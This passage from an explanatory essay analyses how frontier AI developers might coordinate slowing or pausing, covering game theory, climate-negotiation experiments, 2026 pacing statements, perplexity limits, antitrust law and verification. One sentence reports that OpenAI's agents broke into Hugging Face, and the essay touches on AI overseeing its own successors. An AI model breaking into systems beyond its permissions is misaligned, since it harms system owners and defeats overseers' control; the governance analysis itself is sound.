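| 2 | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 40% | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 20% | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0% | 4 | – |

If the other four developers hold back, the fifth loses 4 by joining them and 2 by going ahead. Going ahead reduces its loss by 2 whatever the others do. All five therefore go ahead and lose 10 each, although each would have lost only 4 if all had held back.

The developers could cooperate even if some uncertainty remained. If the number of developers that needed to hold back were equally likely to be four or five, a developer that abandoned a full agreement would raise the risk by 50 percentage points. It would lose 5 to save 4, so the agreement would hold. If three, four and five were equally likely, it would lose only 3.3 by leaving, and the agreement would fall apart. Any fine above 2 would also make holding back the better choice, even with the full range of uncertainty.

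Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea with real money in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and told them each would lose €15 in a simulated climate catastrophe unless the group contributed enough chips to a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Players could make nonbinding pledges beforehand.

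In 20 groups, the players knew they needed 150 chips, and 18 of those groups avoided the catastrophe. In another 20 groups, the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200. Sixteen of these groups contributed so little that the catastrophe was certain, and in the other four its probability was at least 80 per cent. Each expensive chip cut the risk by about one percentage point, which was worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who paid €1 for it.

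Groups that knew the threshold cooperated even when they were uncertain about the size of the loss. Half of them were told only that it would be between €10 and €20. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, but hardly ever when it was wide.

If these results carry over to AI, developers would gain more from agreeing on where the danger begins than on how many people a disaster would kill. That is difficult for biological weapons, because test results for the best models are ambiguous. An exact test score would work as a limit only if exceeding it carried a penalty, because a company that suspects the real danger begins at a higher score will be tempted to go slightly past the limit.

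Cooperation could be easier for AI developers than for the students in these experiments. The students risked small sums and, unlike the handful of AI companies, did not meet the same rivals at every release, where they could retaliate against one that broke its word. But cooperation could also be harder for developers. The students accepted that a catastrophe would follow if they did not pay, whereas many people in AI dispute the equivalent claim about AI, and no student could win a market by letting the others pay.

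That last difference underlies Karnofsky's objection that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In the game, a developer that sees only a 30 per cent chance of disaster if it goes ahead expects to lose 3, less than the 4 it would lose by holding back. It will go ahead even if it knows that all five must hold back and the other four already have. Stronger evidence of the danger might change its mind, but if it also expects to gain a lead, it may need to face a penalty as well.

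### The pacing proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leading developers were openly discussing joint limits. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and people can no longer keep up. In a June essay on the subject, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its requirements, as Felstead lists them, are that several well-resourced developers in more than one country stop under the same conditions, that each can check that the others have stopped, and that they have rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

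On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. The statement, which the blogger Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. So people could sign it whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or might never be necessary.

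Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. A count on the evening of publication, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, suggested that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed hardly any support from xAI, and a limit that depends on every developer could fail if one doesn't take part. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could destroy civilisation, complained that the statement played down the danger. Others saw any such cooperation as a step towards international tyranny.

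Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the others do, which is also true of the five developers when they are unsure how many must hold back. Anthropic's June statement describes a more hopeful situation, in which a company would stop if it could be sure that the others had. Good verification might be enough if Anthropic is right about itself and its rivals, but the companies would also need penalties if they face a prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense.

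Pressure for joint limits grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The lawmakers who sponsored three state frontier AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) and urged developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development.

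On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies agreed on a voluntary accord. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving it legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures concern how each company manages itself, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies also promised to establish common safety standards, which Altman has since presented as an opening for talks about shared limits.

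In his second essay on pacing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks Congress for a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and for outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). One bill before Congress would let a regulator limit the pace of progress. A law could impose penalties that a voluntary accord cannot, but US law alone would not bind Chinese developers.

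### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI made the most specific proposal for a joint limit in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the tokens that follow:

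perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on perplexity would set a minimum. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

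Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when their log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

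Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Perplexity has an advantage over tests for particular dangers because it tracks general progress even when nobody knows which danger will come next. It also gives a precise number, which the climate experiments suggest should help. But in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Developers could therefore agree on an exact limit without knowing how close it was to the danger.

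Developers and states might also have little time to negotiate. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses these figures to estimate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would have taken more than two years at the old rate to reach a limit set 0.05 below the log-perplexity of the best current model, but would take less than four months at the new rate. The acceleration may be partly a measurement error, since OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of text.

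In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit would encourage developers to rely more on that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

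Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it can add much ability without changing the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have done little to slow progress in those years.

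Companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this. An outside body would also have to choose one text for all developers and keep it secret so that none could train on it.

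Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would stay within any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a developer could find subtler ones, and honest changes in training methods could have similar effects. Auditors would need to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to find out its actual capabilities.

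A limit could also leave developers with better training methods that they have found but cannot use. A developer that left the agreement could then use them to catch up very quickly, and a thief could pass them to someone outside it. Alaga and Schuett had warned of a similar jump after a pause. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better pretraining methods, though compliance would be much harder to check.

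They still support a limit on perplexity, because even a temporary one would gain time and developers could improve the standard later. Pachocki himself had acknowledged several of its weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made after pretraining. Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone, but it could still be one of several measures. Adding a measure of what finished models can do would close the largest gap, though developers would then have to agree on tests as well.

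### The obstacle of competition law

An agreement among developers to pause may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. A coordinated pause looks very much like such an agreement, because the companies promise to stop developing and releasing products.

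Felstead finds that the legal risk varies between Alaga and Schuett's four versions. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because a violation requires an agreement and each company decides for itself. A formal pausing agreement carries the highest risk. A mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If Congress required the pause, the legal risk would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

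To be reliable, a pause would need firm commitments, a duty for companies to notify one another, ways to check compliance and consequences for leaving. These features would also make it easier to prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competition on price would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be the harm. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a defence based on catastrophic risks from AI. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

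On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement among competitors. They based the accusation on the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development, which is much less than a formal agreement. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of competition law that would let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

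The lawsuit may be weak, since executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. But it gives companies a reason to be careful about explaining what evidence would make them stop, and rivals would need that explanation before they could trust one another.

The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Caution about an exemption is reasonable because the leading developers have the most to gain from keeping newcomers out, and talks about a joint limit could easily turn to prices or release dates. Felstead, who wants the law to allow some cooperation on safety, also rejects a general exemption. He suggests that regulators explain when a court should weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. Companies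 would still face private lawsuits, but their lawyers could rely on the guidance.

### What states could agree and how they could check it

A limit that applied only to American developers would not cover Chinese ones. When he signed the employees' statement, Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, argued that a worldwide agreement was unnecessary at first. He thought that if the United States and China made a commitment, the countries they influence would follow.

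The game with five developers supports starting with fewer parties. Suppose instead that there are only two players, each a government that can bind its own companies, and that the chances are equal that one or both must hold back. Each government that holds back cuts the risk by 50 percentage points, gaining 5 and giving up 4. Both would therefore hold back despite being unsure of the threshold. This depends on both governments fearing the disaster as much as the game assumes, and on neither wanting the lead more than it assumes.

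Trump's position in October suggested that the United States was not ready for such an agreement. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. The employees' statement had asked the US government to lead the international effort, so his refusal left that effort without the leader they wanted.

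A long-standing objection to a pause is that China would catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett considered this worry overblown. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The last reason has not held up, since Chinese companies now build models such as Kimi K2.7, but it is still reasonable to argue that pauses would be short.

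In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills in Congress intended to do so. A larger lead would make it easier for American developers to slow down. But China would have less reason to trust an agreement with a country that was also trying to hold it back, so efforts to slow China may conflict with efforts to reach an agreement with it.

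Any agreement would need checks that work even when the parties distrust one another. Alaga and Schuett suggested that cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause, and that future chips might run only models an auditor had approved. They also wanted to protect whistleblowers, who may be the best source of information about a company's secret project.

Anthropic has begun publishing information that could help developers and states agree on joint limits. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The figures on computing power would be the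 most useful during a pause, because a developer that said it had stopped a large training run would have to show what its chips were doing instead.

Companies will want to keep much of the evidence secret, but the parties to an agreement may not need to see all of it. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk even though the company removed most of the evidence behind them. An inspector could likewise tell rivals that a company was keeping to the limit without revealing how it trains its models. But the rivals would have to trust the inspector, and neither the United States nor China is likely to trust one chosen by the other.

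A limit on large training runs would probably be the easiest for states to check. Such runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, although inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model. To check a limit on perplexity, inspectors would need to run an agreed text through each country's most advanced unreleased models. Limits on research methods would be the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can remember a new idea and use it elsewhere without taking any files.
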